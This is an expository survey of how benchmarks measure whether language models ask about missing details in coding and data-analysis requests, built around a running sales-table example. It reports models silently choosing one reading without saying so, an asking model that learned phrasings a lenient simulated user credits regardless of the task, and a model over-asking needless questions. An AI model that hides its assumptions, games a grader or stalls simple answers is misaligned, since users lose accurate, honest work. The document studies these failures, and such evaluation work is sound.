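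These explanations came after the fact, and the study's counts cast doubt on them. The study also tested edits that added typing errors and formatting noise without removing anything. These turned 296 wrong answers into right ones (the study's total minus the counts for its other edits), compared with 294 for the deletions. The study treats agreement between models as stronger evidence, and counts 27 problems that a deletion fixed for at least two of the ten models. But if each model's gains had fallen on the 1,055 problems at random, about 30 problems would have met that standard. Some deleted lines may have been misleading, but most of the gains could be chance effects of changing the text at all.

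A faulty reference answer can also raise the score on data questions. If a tester deletes the grade range from the BIRD question whose reference query wrongly includes kindergarten, a model that uses the broader column matches the faulty query and passes.

Reporting only the average hides all this. A tester learns more by counting the changes in each direction, question by question, and including a harmless rewording of each question as a control. On the ladder of Gliozzo and colleagues, 337 questions went from pass to fail between the fullest and the shortest request, and only 22 went from fail to pass, so chance changes can't explain the fall in the pass rate.

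### Checking one deletion from the sales table

Suppose a tester wants to delete "revenue" from "Which brand had the highest total revenue in 2023?" The checks could go as follows.

1. Ask the model the complete question. It should answer A every time. If it doesn't, the item can't say anything about missing details.
2. Delete the word and read what remains. "Which brand had the highest total in 2023?" is grammatical and doesn't hint at a column.
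3. Work out the answer under every sensible reading. Total revenue gives A and total units give B. The number of sales also gives B, with 4 rows against 3 and 1. There are two possible answers, so the word made a difference on this table.
4. Search everything else the model will see, including column descriptions and earlier messages, for a sign that the dealer means revenue.
5. Give the detail back. Add an exchange in which the model asks what to total and the dealer replies "revenue". The model should now answer A.
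6. Change the data to expose a remembered answer. If brand C's one sale had brought in 110 instead of 60, C would lead on revenue and B would still lead on units. A model that goes on answering A is not working from the table.

The tester could also run the shortened question three times and apply the categories of Pu and colleagues, with A as the correct answer. If the model assumes revenue every time, it answers A three times and the deletion counts as benign. If it assumes revenue in some runs and units in others, the deletion is divergent. If it assumes units every time, it never succeeds, and the deletion is either outcome-critical or a new task, depending on whether the judge objects to the assumption. The category therefore depends on which assumption the model makes, even though the question and the table stay the same. A tester who kept only outcome-critical deletions would drop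 this one for a model that silently assumes revenue, although that model is guessing just as much as one that assumes units.

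## Testing whether the model asks for the missing parameter

A test that grades only the final result can't distinguish a model that noticed a missing parameter from one that guessed well. Deleting the parameter from a complete request lets the tester check whether the model noticed, because the deleted text determines both what the model should ask and the answer. If the tester changes "Which brand had the highest total revenue in 2023?" to "Which brand did best in 2023?", the model should ask what "best" means, and the answer is "total revenue".

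### Counting the replies that contain no code

*HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024) was an early test of this kind, using programming problems. Wu and Fard rewrote the 164 problems of HumanEval by hand to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, or two of these at once, which gave 762 versions. One original problem asks for a function that returns a list "with elements incremented by 1" and gives two examples. The incomplete version stops at "incremented" and has no examples, so the model should ask "by how much?" The editing took about 100 hours and the review another 30. Wu and Fard had first tried using a language model for the edits, but it didn't reliably produce problems that required a question.

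Wu and Fard prompted each model to write code or ask clarifying questions, then scored the first replies on two measures. The *communication rate* is the share of first replies that contain no code. The *good question rate* is the share of first replies whose questions would recover all the missing information, as judged by an evaluator based on GPT-3.5. The same evaluator answered the questions, and the model then wrote its final program.

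More than 60% of the replies from each of the five models were still code. DeepSeek Chat had the highest communication rate, at 38%, and CodeQwen1.5 Chat the lowest, at 5%. On the incomplete problems alone, the rates ranged from 1% for CodeQwen1.5 Chat to 49% for DeepSeek Coder, with GPT-3.5 at 32%. GPT-3.5 solved 66% of the original problems but only 28% of the incomplete ones. In a further experiment, Wu and Fard removed words at random. GPT-3.5 asked questions on no more than 6% of the problems when half the words were removed, and on about 54% when nine tenths were.

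These models are long out of date. The second measure, the good question rate, never worked well. CodeQwen1.5 Chat left out code in only 5% of its replies, yet the evaluator credited 42% of all its replies with good questions. Some models added explanations to their code, which the evaluator counted as questions. Six graduate students who checked a sample of replies applied a stricter standard for good questions than the evaluator did. The rate also depended heavily on the prompt. Rewording the prompt raised GPT-3.5's rate from 13% to 36%.

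### One key question for each deletion

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the general judgment of quality with a specific question for each gap, or missing detail. Two doctoral students deleted text from 419 tasks in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, without adding or rewording anything. This left 199 tasks with one gap, 169 with two and 51 with three. For each gap, the students wrote one *key question* and took its answer from the deleted text. They worked separately and then checked each other's edits. Each shortened problem had to read naturally, the remaining text could not reliably supply the missing detail, and the stored answers had to be enough to restore the original.

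The test runs as follows:

1. The model receives the shortened problem. It must return code or ask exactly one question.
2. If it asks, GPT-4o compares the question with the key questions three times and takes the majority verdict.
3. A match earns the stored answer. Any other question gets a standard reply that nothing is ambiguous on that point.
4. The exchange continues until the model writes code or reaches the limit of six rounds.
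5. The grader runs the code on the hidden tests of the original problem.

GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with human ones (a kappa of 0.89), and the simulated user can't improvise because it gives stored answers. However, a model that asks about a real gap the students overlooked still gets the standard reply that there is no gap.

### Scoring the questions

The main measure is the *Turn-discounted Key Question Rate* (TKQR), which gives more credit to key questions that come early. Suppose the model asks *n* questions on a task with *K* key questions. Let *h*ᵢ be 1 if question *i* matches a key question that the model hasn't already asked, and 0 otherwise. Then

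TKQR = [*h*₁/log₂2 + *h*₂/log₂3 + … + *h*ₙ/log₂(*n* + 1)] / [1/log₂2 + 1/log₂3 + … + 1/log₂(*m* + 1)]

where *m* is the smaller of *n* and *K*. The numerator adds up the hits, each worth less the later it comes. The denominator is the highest total that a model could have reached with that many questions.

Suppose the dealer's table covers several years, and the tester deletes both the measure and the year, leaving "Which brand did best?" There are then two key questions, one about the measure and one about the year. A model asks about the measure, then ties, then the year, so the hits are 1, 0, 1. The numerator is 1 + 0 + 1/log₂4 = 1.5, the denominator is 1 + 1/log₂3 = 1.63, and the TKQR is 0.92. If the model had asked about ties first, the numerator would have been 0.63 + 0.5 = 1.13 and the TKQR 0.69.

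The formula can give a perfect score to a model that never learns the year. Because *m* depends on how many questions the model asks, a model that asks only about the measure and then writes code has *n* = *m* = 1 and scores 1. The formula also doesn't penalize pointless questions asked after the last key question.

A second measure, *Optimal Round Adherence* (ORA), is supposed to catch both faults by comparing *n* with a target number of rounds *T*:

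ORA = exp(−(*n* − *T*)² / 2σ²), with σ ≈ 0.425*T*

The target *T* is the number of key questions plus one, with the extra round for the code. But *n* is defined to count only rounds with a question. If this definition is taken literally, a model that asks the one question a task needs and then writes correct code has *n* = 1 and *T* = 2, so it scores 0.5. It would score 1 if it added a useless question. Plain counts of questions asked and gaps found are easier to interpret than either measure.

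### Few questions, and large losses

The 419 tasks have an average of 1.65 gaps each. The second-to-last column gives the share of tasks solved from the complete problem, and the last column gives the share solved from the shortened problem when the model could ask questions.

| Model | Questions per task | TKQR | Complete problem | Shortened, could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 35.0% | 27.2% |
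| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 47.5% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 50.0% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 52.5% | 41.1% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. They all did even worse on the shortened problem when they could not ask questions. When Fang and colleagues put the key questions and their answers into the conversation from the start, the models did almost as well as they had on the complete problem. Most of the loss therefore comes from missing information that the models could have obtained by asking.

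Reasoning at length before replying didn't make models ask more questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with reasoning than without. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than the tasks required, but many of them weren't about the missing parameter.

Models that asked more questions didn't reliably lose fewer points. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked about five times as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, but both lost about 11 points. Claude presumably filled in many missing details correctly without asking, either by inferring them from the rest of the problem or by remembering the original problems, which are public.

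Some of the deletions may also remove nothing the model needs. In one published failure, the problem describes a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations on it. The deleted sentence stated that the stack never runs out, which a reader can work out from the two numbers. The model's program crashed because it started with an empty stack, even though the shortened problem still specified 100 cards. In another failure, the deletion removed a worked example, but the problem still specified the "shortest palindrome" that begins with a given string. The model returned a longer one. Fang and colleagues present both as failures to ask about missing information. I would call them ordinary mistakes, because a careful programmer would have had no reason to ask.

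Fang and colleagues also report that performance drops sharply when a problem has several gaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the gap in 27% of the tasks with one gap, and found both in 8% of the tasks with two. That is about what you would expect if the model had a 27% chance of finding each gap independently, since it would then find both about 7% of the time (0.27²). So a second gap doesn't seem to make the first harder to notice.

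The kind of gap matters more, though some categories probably contain only a handful of gaps. Three of the five models tested without reasoning asked about every missing rule on numerical precision, such as how many decimal places to print. For missing comparison rules, such as which quantity to compare by and how to break ties, the best model asked the key question 12.5% of the time. The dealer's "Which brand did best?" is closest to this category.

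### Relevant questions that miss the decisive choice

Contest problems are long and precise, while data requests are short and rely on a table that the user knows better than the model. Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Asking but Missing*, studied what models ask about such requests. Their earlier comparison of Python and SQL had shown that answers to a model's questions improve its code. This time they wanted to know why the code is often still wrong afterwards. They split the work into three phases:

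1. **Raise questions.** The model sees the request, the column names and types, some sample values and any background notes. Before writing code, it lists the choices that the input leaves open. For each one it states what it would assume, what the alternatives are and what it would ask. A checklist in the prompt covers five areas: which data to use, which business rules apply, how to compute the result, what form the result should take, and what to do about missing or empty values.
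2. **Answer them.** A program looks up questions of fact in the data. A language model answers questions about rules and methods from the reference program, in plain language and without showing any code.
3. **Write the program.** The model writes pandas code from the original input, its questions and the answers.

The test records each phase, so a second language model can trace a wrong result to the first phase where the missing parameter was mishandled. Either the assistant never asked about the parameter, or the answer was inadequate, or the assistant ignored or mistranslated a good answer.

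Hu and colleagues call the first of these failures *underspecified decision completion*. The model asks sensible questions and gets correct answers, but it never asks about the choice that determines the result, and makes that choice itself. In one example, the request was for the school in Contra Costa with the most test takers. Qwen3.6-27B asked which column identifies the county, how to resolve ties, which name column to show and what to do if the number of test takers is missing. It followed all four answers but returned a blank, because the table also has summary rows with no school name, and one of them had the highest number. The reference program excludes those rows and returns Dougherty Valley High.

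The test used 1,534 questions from BIRD. All twelve models did better when their clarifying questions were answered, with gains ranging from 3 points for a small Llama model to 28 points for GPT-5.4-mini. The table covers the four models whose remaining failures Hu and colleagues traced.

| Model | Correct without questions | Correct with answered questions | Remaining failures where the model never raised the decisive choice |
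|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 62.8% | 73.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.1% | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59.9% | 77.8% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 81.7% | 72.2% |

These failures occur on 10% to 17% of the 1,534 questions, depending on the model. Two people traced a sample of 120 failures without seeing the automatic labels. Their judgments matched the labels in 84% of cases, and they also found this type of failure to be the most common.

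The models' questions were mostly relevant. On the requests that still failed, 84% of the questions concerned a choice that the reference program makes, and the questions covered 75% of those choices. But a failed request involved about 2.7 such choices on average, and missing one is often enough to change the result. If a model covers each choice with a probability of 75%, it covers all of them less than half the time (0.75^2.7 ≈ 0.46).

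### What counts as a missed choice

Hu and colleagues used the BIRD questions unchanged. With no deleted text to work from, they used the reference program to infer what a model should have asked. They count a choice if it could change the output on *some* dataset with the same columns. This definition is broader than that of a required parameter, which has to change the result on the data at hand.

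It also includes choices that a user shouldn't have to make. Anyone who asks "which school" wants the name of a school, and an assistant that could look at the rows would see the blank name and skip it. But nothing in the table can tell the assistant which measure of "best" the dealer has in mind. According to the study's labels, the input held no clue to the right choice in only about a third of the missed cases. In 7% to 13% of the missed cases, the input explicitly specified the choice and the model overlooked it.

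Another weakness is that many of BIRD's reference programs are faulty. A model that asks about a faulty step will get the wrong answer and pass by following it, so some of the improvement from asking may come from learning the annotators' mistakes.

The checklist accounts for much of the gain. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose from 38% to 48% when it could ask any questions without a checklist, and to 66% with the checklist. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 62% to 65% without the checklist and to 75% with it. But Hu and colleagues based the checklist's five areas on errors that three models made on these same BIRD questions, so it may help less with a company's own data.

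### Simulated users that answer from code

A simulated user needs enough information to convey what the user wants, but not so much that it gives the task away. *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConDABench, a benchmark of 1,420 data questions meant to strike this balance. A language model drew the questions from 338 published articles and notebooks about public datasets. The questions are often incomplete even though nothing was deleted from them, because the articles don't explain every step.

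One example, adapted from the benchmark, uses an article that reports a correlation of −0.1259 between the budgets and ratings of low-budget horror films but doesn't define "low-budget". To find the definition, one model writes analysis code, and a second model, which has the published figure, sends the code back for revision until its output matches. The output matches with a threshold of $1,000,000, though another threshold might also produce the same figure.

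The simulated user, which Dutta and colleagues call the *user proxy*, is given the question, the data and this code, but not the final answer. If an assistant asks what counts as low-budget, the proxy reads the threshold from the code. Without the code, the proxy might make up a threshold, such as $5,000,000, and the grader would then fail an assistant that used it.

The code also contains every other parameter, so the proxy could easily reveal one unprompted. To prevent this, the proxy first classifies each message from the assistant as an answer, a request for clarification or a request for confirmation. Any answer, right or wrong, ends the conversation, so the proxy can't correct an assistant that never asked.

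Scores still depend on which model plays the user. An assistant running on GPT-4o scored 59.0% when GPT-4o was also the simulated user and the grader. The same assistant scored 63.1% when Qwen3-32B replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user and GPT-4o remained the grader. Dutta and colleagues describe Qwen as slightly more lenient. A four-point difference is enough to reorder several models in their ranking, so scores from tests with different simulated users aren't comparable.

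### When the simulated user gives the detail away

The evaluator in HumanEvalComm had no such safeguard. It saw both the original and the modified problem, and was told to supply answers that recover the original requirements. The graduate students found that when a model had asked nothing, the evaluator still supplied the missing information in 33% to 41% of cases for four of the five models. The models then had that information when they wrote their final code.

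A vague question can have the same effect. In one example from Wu and Fard, the task is to count how often one piece of text occurs in another, and the deleted requirement is to include overlapping cases. DeepSeek Coder asked what to do if the text doesn't occur, what to do if it is empty, and whether there were "any specific constraints or requirements". The evaluator replied that there were none "other than counting the overlapping cases". Wu and Fard present this as a success, and the evaluator rated the questions as good, although none of them mentions overlaps. The final program, as printed, counts only cases that don't overlap, though they report that it passed every test.

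*Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem *oracle leakage*. It divides the simulated user into a *matcher*, which decides which gaps a question addresses, and a *responder*, which writes the reply. The matcher can leak by matching a question to a gap it doesn't address, and the responder can leak by adding details that nobody requested.

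For the dealer's shortened request, "Which brand did best in 2023?", the reference answer is A. The tested model counts units unless told otherwise, so without help it answers B.

| What the model does | Result with a careful simulated user | Result with an over-helpful one |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which measure to use | Learns "total revenue", answers A | Learns "total revenue", answers A |
| Asks whether to add a chart | Learns "no", answers B | Learns "no, just the brand with the highest total revenue", answers A |
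| Asks "Could you clarify what you want?" | Hears the request again, answers B | Learns "the highest total revenue", answers A |
| Writes code without asking | Gets no reply, answers B | Learns "I meant total revenue", answers A |

Suppose that in 100 conversations the model does these four things 30, 20, 10 and 40 times, respectively. It notices the missing measure 30 times whichever user it talks to, but the number of passes depends on the user. It passes 30 times with the careful user, 60 times with a user that answers every question too generously but stays silent when there is no question, and all 100 times with a user that also corrects its code.

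A real dealer might answer "Could you clarify what you want?" with "the one that made us the most money", so the careful user in the table may be too strict. What counts as leakage always depends on what we assume a real user would say. Ghoroghchian and colleagues use a deterministic simulated user with stored answers as their standard, and acknowledge that it only approximates a person.

### Measuring the leak

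To separate asking from coding, Ghoroghchian and colleagues have one model ask the questions and another write the SQL. On tasks they made by rewriting BIRD questions, the second model succeeded 26.3% of the time when no clarifying questions were asked, 66.7% after the first model had asked its own, and 86.2% when it had the answer to every known gap. The first model's questions raised the success rate by about 40 points, and better ones could have added nearly 20 more. These figures come from the deterministic simulated user, so a language model playing the user can't have inflated them by saying too much.

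Two of their checks for leakage are easy to copy. One is to send the simulated user only empty questions, such as "Could you clarify what you want?" and "Please elaborate", and count how many gaps it credits. The other is to show the asking model the wrong request. If the model sees a request about hospital patients while the simulated user still has the dealer's request about brands, few of the model's questions should hit a gap in the dealer's request.

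On one of the six datasets, a simulated user based on Qwen3-14B credited the wrongly informed model with 9.9% of the gaps, while one based on Gemma-3-27B credited it with 70.9%. With the correct request, the success rate on that dataset was 57.7% with the Qwen user and 69.3% with the Gemma user, although the asking and coding models were the same. Leakage probably explains part of this difference, but the study can't show how much, because a different reply also changes what the model asks next.

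A responder can leak more when it has access to the solution. Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested this with questions that covered every gap but ended by requesting as much detail as possible, including the exact SQL. Letting the responder read the reference query increased the success gained through leakage by up to 10.4 percentage points, though it made no detectable difference on one dataset. Stored answers, like those in ClarifyCodeBench, prevent this kind of leak, but a lenient matcher can still return them for the wrong question.

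Leakage does more harm if developers use the simulated user to train a model, since the model can learn whatever wording gets a reply. After Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained their asking model with the deterministic user, the share of gaps it asked about rose from 68% to 77% on average. But when they tested it with the Gemma user and the wrong request, it got more undeserved credit than before training on four of five datasets. They suspect it had learned phrasings that Gemma credits whatever the task.

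## Silent guesses, stated assumptions and when each is acceptable

An assistant gets credit on question-quality metrics only if it asks a question. But it could help the dealer more by stating what it assumed or by giving the answer for each measure.

### Five replies to the same request

An assistant could reply to "Which brand did best in 2023?" in five ways:

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
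| Clarification question | "Do you mean total revenue, cars sold or average sale?" |
| Stated assumption | "Brand A, taking 'best' to mean the highest total revenue." |
| Several answers side by side | "Brand A on total revenue (105), B on cars sold (20), C on average sale (60)." |
| Silent guess | "Brand A." |
| Refusal | "I can't answer that question." |

An assistant could write the same code whether it states its assumption or guesses silently, but a dealer who meant units has a chance to notice the mistake only if the assumption is stated. A refusal makes sense when the table lacks the data, as when a user asks for profit and the table has no costs. For the dealer's request, a refusal gives neither an answer nor a hint about what to add to the request.

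Commercial assistants mix these replies. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu and colleagues describe several assistants based on the products' documentation. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects a question that it classifies as ambiguous but suggests alternatives, so its refusal works much like a clarifying question. Databricks' Genie asks for clarification when the people who set it up have told it to. When these assistants answer, they choose one reading of the request and state it.

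### Replies that fit two descriptions

Some replies fit more than one row of the table, so a grader needs a rule for them. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the replies of tool-using models with a program that checks for a tool call, then for phrases typical of a refusal, a question or a request for confirmation, in that order. The first match decides the label. If an assistant runs the revenue query and asks "Or did you mean units?" in the same reply, the program labels the reply a tool call. "I can't rank the brands until I know the measure. Revenue or units?" would probably count as a refusal, though most people would call it a question.

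An assumption may also appear only in the code. Suppose the program contains the comment `# best = highest total revenue` but the dealer sees only "Brand A". A grader that reads the whole output would count the assumption as stated, even though it is a silent guess to a dealer who doesn't read code. Assumptions are stated so that the user can catch a mistake, so the grader should judge what the user sees.

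"Brand A had the highest total revenue" is another borderline case. It gives the basis of the answer but doesn't mention that "best" could mean something else. A dealer who meant units sold will probably notice, but one who skims the reply may not. Xu and colleagues give credit for naming a choice only if the explanation makes clear that other choices were possible.

Graders also disagree about replies that answer both readings of a request side by side. Xu and colleagues consider such a reply the best response to an open request. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how efficiently a conversation reaches the answer that one user wants, and treats such a reply as a series of separate assumptions.

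### Models that could give both readings and give one

Xu and colleagues tested how often models disclose a choice, using sets of three requests that differ in a single phrase. In a database of rental films, one request is for the average of each film's daily price, and another is for the average price divided by the average rental period. The third, open request is just for the "average rental price per day", which is what either of the others becomes without the phrase that specifies the calculation. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the first calculation gives $2.00, the average of $3 and $1. The second gives $1.50, which is $6 divided by the average period of four days.

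The team generated queries on 12 existing benchmark databases and had a language model write the requests. Code and two reviewer models then checked that the three requests in each set differed only in the intended choice. Two authors reviewed the 307 sets that passed and kept the 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. The results cover 204 of these. All the choices concern how to calculate something, such as whether to count rows or distinct customers, rather than which column to measure.

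The prompt told the model to mention any important assumption that the request didn't settle, and to add SQL for other plausible readings. The four models answered the specific requests correctly in 80% to 98% of the sets. But in sets where a model computed both readings correctly when asked for each, it often returned only one for the open request. Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both in 58% of these sets, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. Across all 204 sets, the models mentioned that there was a choice in 38% to 70%.

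In 72% to 94% of the sets where a model left out a reading, it computed that reading correctly when asked for it directly, so most of these omissions weren't due to a lack of skill. Ties were the hardest to notice, probably because the choice depends on a detail of the SQL that the request never mentions. No model returned both readings for more than one of the sets about ties.

The results may differ when the missing parameter is a column. Xu and colleagues also gave each model 40 questions from AMBROSIA, an older benchmark of ambiguous database questions, in which a phrase could refer to more than one column or value. The models could compute only 48% to 56% of the readings they had left out, so a reminder to report alternatives would probably help less on such questions.

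### A reference answer for every reading

In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) grade replies against a separate reference answer for each reading of a request. They work with Indian mutual funds and can compute all of these answers from public records. Each fund comes in a Direct and a Regular plan, which hold the same investments but charge different fees. Someone who asks about the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund could mean the Direct plan, which gained 14.72% a year over three years, or the Regular plan, which gained 13.97%. The answer also depends on whether the investor paid in a lump sum or monthly.

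In one study, eleven current models received tables with the figures for both plans. Two language models read each answer and recorded the main figure, the plan, the way of investing and any mention of an alternative. Code then compared these records with the references. It identified the plan by the label in the answer because the two returns can be too close to tell apart by the number alone.

When the question left the plan or the way of investing open, 149 of 713 answers (21%) did not say what they had assumed. Five of the eleven models gave 140 of these. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave none, but they were also the two readers of the answers, and the count leaves out answers on which they disagreed. In 81 cases the model assumed a lump sum without saying so, although the investor had written "I have been investing" since 2021, which suggests regular payments.

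Giving both answers didn't make the replies neutral. In 130 of 145 answers that showed both plans, the model started with the plan that came first in the table. When the researchers swapped the columns, the plan listed first changed in 61 of 84 pairs. If the dealer's table had `units` before `revenue`, an assistant might list brand B first just because of the column order.

Another study tested models on data that didn't contain the requested figure. A tool returned a single record with an unclear label, such as a "growth" figure that was the monthly change in a category's total assets. When asked for the net inflow (the money investors put in minus what they took out), GPT-4.1 reported this figure, 84,955 crore rupees, instead of the true 29,329 crore. Three older models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126 with such records, but only 7 out of 126 when they were given every candidate figure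 with a clear label. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 38 wrong answers out of 126 with the unclear records, and it mostly pointed out the problem or asked. These errors come from a gap in the data as much as from a gap in the request, so they don't measure how often models silently guess a missing parameter.

Yadav and colleagues then had GPT-6.1 Sol grade the older models' answers. They gave it the data and a description of each field, but not the reading the user intended. It caught 40 of the 44 answers that had put the user's label on the wrong figure, but accepted 42 of 52 answers that had silently chosen one reading of a vague question. It was told to check whether the response answered the question as asked, and "Brand A" does answer "Which brand did best?" To catch silent guesses, the instructions would have to require a stated basis for each answer, which Yadav and colleagues did not test.

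### Ten identical answers

Some tools look for missing details by asking a model for the same program several times. They run the programs on test inputs and group those that behave alike. If there is more than one group, the tool treats the request as incomplete and asks about the difference. If all the programs behave alike, it returns one of them.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this assumption on underspecified versions of common programming benchmarks, including MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. They sampled ten programs for each task that was missing one or more requirements. All ten behaved alike on 66% of the tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 56% for GPT-4.1-mini and 50% for Qwen3-32B.

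All ten of GPT-4.1-mini's programs agreed but were wrong on 32% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 11% of the original ones. On another 24% of the incomplete tasks, they agreed and were right, because the model guessed well or the deletion left no real gap. The tool never asks about a choice that the model always makes the same way. When a simulated user answered the tool's questions, the model's accuracy on the incomplete tasks rose from 33% to 51%, still below the 76% it reached on the originals.

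Small samples explain part of the problem. If a model has a chance *ε* of producing a different program each time, *k* programs all agree with probability (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. For ten programs, this is about 5% when *ε* is 26%. So after ten identical programs, we can be 95% confident only that *ε* is below 26%. Getting that bound below 1% takes about 300 identical programs.

Even 300 identical programs wouldn't show that the request is complete, because the model may make the same guess every time. Differing programs don't prove that something is missing either, since a model can also give different answers to a complete request that is too hard for it.

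In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, asking Claude Sonnet 5.5 for an explanation produced both readings more often than sampling its SQL five times. Across 55 of their sets, a single reply that included an explanation gave both readings in 34, while five SQL samples contained both in at most 14.

### When a question is worth its cost

Whether the assistant should ask depends on how likely its best guess is to be right and on the costs of a mistake and of a question. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is right, *E* the cost of an error that the user doesn't notice, and *c* the cost of a question. A silent guess costs nothing when it is right and *E* when it is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*E*. If a question always settles the matter, its cost is *c*. The assistant should therefore ask when

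*c* < (1 − *p*)*E*

Suppose revenue is the right measure with probability 0.6, and a wrong answer wastes ten minutes. Guessing wastes 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask when answering the question would take the dealer less than four minutes.

The value of *p* could come from a company's history, such as the 60/25/15 split among earlier analyses, if people who leave out the measure want the same things as everyone else. It shouldn't come from repeated samples of the model's answers, because a model that always picks revenue would give a *p* near 1 regardless of which measure the dealer meant.

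The rule also assumes that all wrong guesses are equally bad, that only one detail is missing, and that the dealer knows the answer and the assistant uses it correctly. If a question resolves the missing detail only with probability *q*, and the assistant otherwise uses its guess, the assistant should ask when *c* < *q*(1 − *p*)*E*. With *q* at 0.75, the limit in the example drops from four minutes to three.

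Decision theorists call the expected benefit of an answer the *value of information*. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents by comparing the best available question with acting now. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) credits Paek and Horvitz with describing the choice between acting and asking in this way in 2000. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents an assistant that estimates the benefit by simulating what would happen after an answer. The assistant completed more tasks with fewer questions than the alternatives it was compared with. One of those alternatives chose questions by how much uncertainty they would remove, regardless of how serious an error would be.

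People roughly follow the rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 118 people rate how likely they would be to ask before carrying out an instruction. In a low-stakes case, a friend wants a pot from "the cabinet" and there may be more than one cabinet. In a high-stakes case, the risk is breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rating for asking was about 20 points higher with two options than with one, but no higher with three than with two. It was also about 4 points higher when a mistake would be more serious. The similar ratings for two and three options fit the rule if asking takes little effort, because the risk of an error with two options already justifies asking.

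### How a stated assumption lowers the cost of an error

*E* is the cost of an error that goes unnoticed, and stating the assumption makes errors easier to notice. Suppose the dealer spots a wrong measure with probability *n* and then spends *r* minutes on a correction. The average cost of a wrong guess falls from *E* to

*E*′ = *nr* + (1 − *n*)*E*

If the dealer notices a wrong assumption 80% of the time and correcting it takes one minute, *E*′ is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 minutes. A guess is wrong 40% of the time, so the dealer loses about 1.1 minutes on average with a stated assumption, compared with 4 minutes with a silent guess. A question that takes two minutes is therefore better than a silent guess but worse than a stated assumption.

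The table repeats the calculation for different stakes, ignoring the few seconds it takes to read the assumption.

| Cost of an unnoticed error | Silent guess | Stated assumption | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (idle curiosity) | 0.8 min | 0.5 min | 2 min |
| 10 minutes (a figure for a meeting) | 4 min | 1.1 min | 2 min |
| 10 hours (an order for new stock) | 240 min | 48 min | 2 min |

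With these numbers, the stated assumption is the better choice until the time lost to an unnoticed error reaches about 21 minutes. Beyond that, the assistant should ask. The result depends heavily on *n*. If the assumption is in a code comment that the dealer never reads, *n* is 0 and the stated assumption loses as much time as a silent guess.

A silent guess is acceptable when the guess is almost certainly right or a mistake hardly matters. If a guess has a 99% chance of being right and a mistake wastes ten minutes, the expected loss is six seconds, about as long as it takes to read a sentence stating the assumption. If an assistant added such a sentence for every rule it applied, including how it would have handled ties, the one assumption that matters would be hard to find.

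Showing several answers side by side can be better still, because the dealer gets the right figure at once if the intended measure is among them. Xu and colleagues built a system that lists the possible readings of a request and then answers each one separately. They tested it with a simulated user on AMBROSIA questions, one in five of which were ambiguous, and it took 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarification question. The simulated user always recognized the intended answer, which real users may not. The approach also gets unwieldy when several details are missing, since two missing details with three readings each produce nine answers.

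### The case for asking and the case against

Models often fail to ask when people would. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) had two annotators judge 100 deliberately vague queries, and each thought at least 96% called for a clarifying question. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-27B asked one for roughly 2% of such queries. The annotators saw the complete query next to the vague one, though, which made the missing details easy to spot.

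Models that are told to be careful can ask too many questions. Yadav and colleagues instructed a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to compare what the user wants with what each data field measures before answering. On the records with unclear labels, wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but questions to the user rose from 1 to 33 and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to 0. Even with clearly labeled data, the model asked unnecessary questions in 21 of 53 cases. They calculated that the instructions were worthwhile only if a needless question is between half as bad and about as bad as a wrong answer. If it is less bad than that, always asking is at least as good, and if it is worse, it is better to omit the instructions.

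Yadav and colleagues prefer that an assistant use what it knows about the investor. Failing that, it should state the basis for its answer and name the alternatives, and ask only if it has no basis for an answer. This approach suits a request with two or three possible meanings when the assistant can compute an answer for each. It suits the stock order less well, because a dealer who overlooks the stated basis could lose a day's work.

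Questions may also make users less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement stated in the task. People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. A dealer who has just answered "total revenue" might likewise be less inclined to check whether the assistant used the right year. The rule above leaves out this risk because it counts only the error the question is meant to prevent.

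### Why a test needs complete requests too

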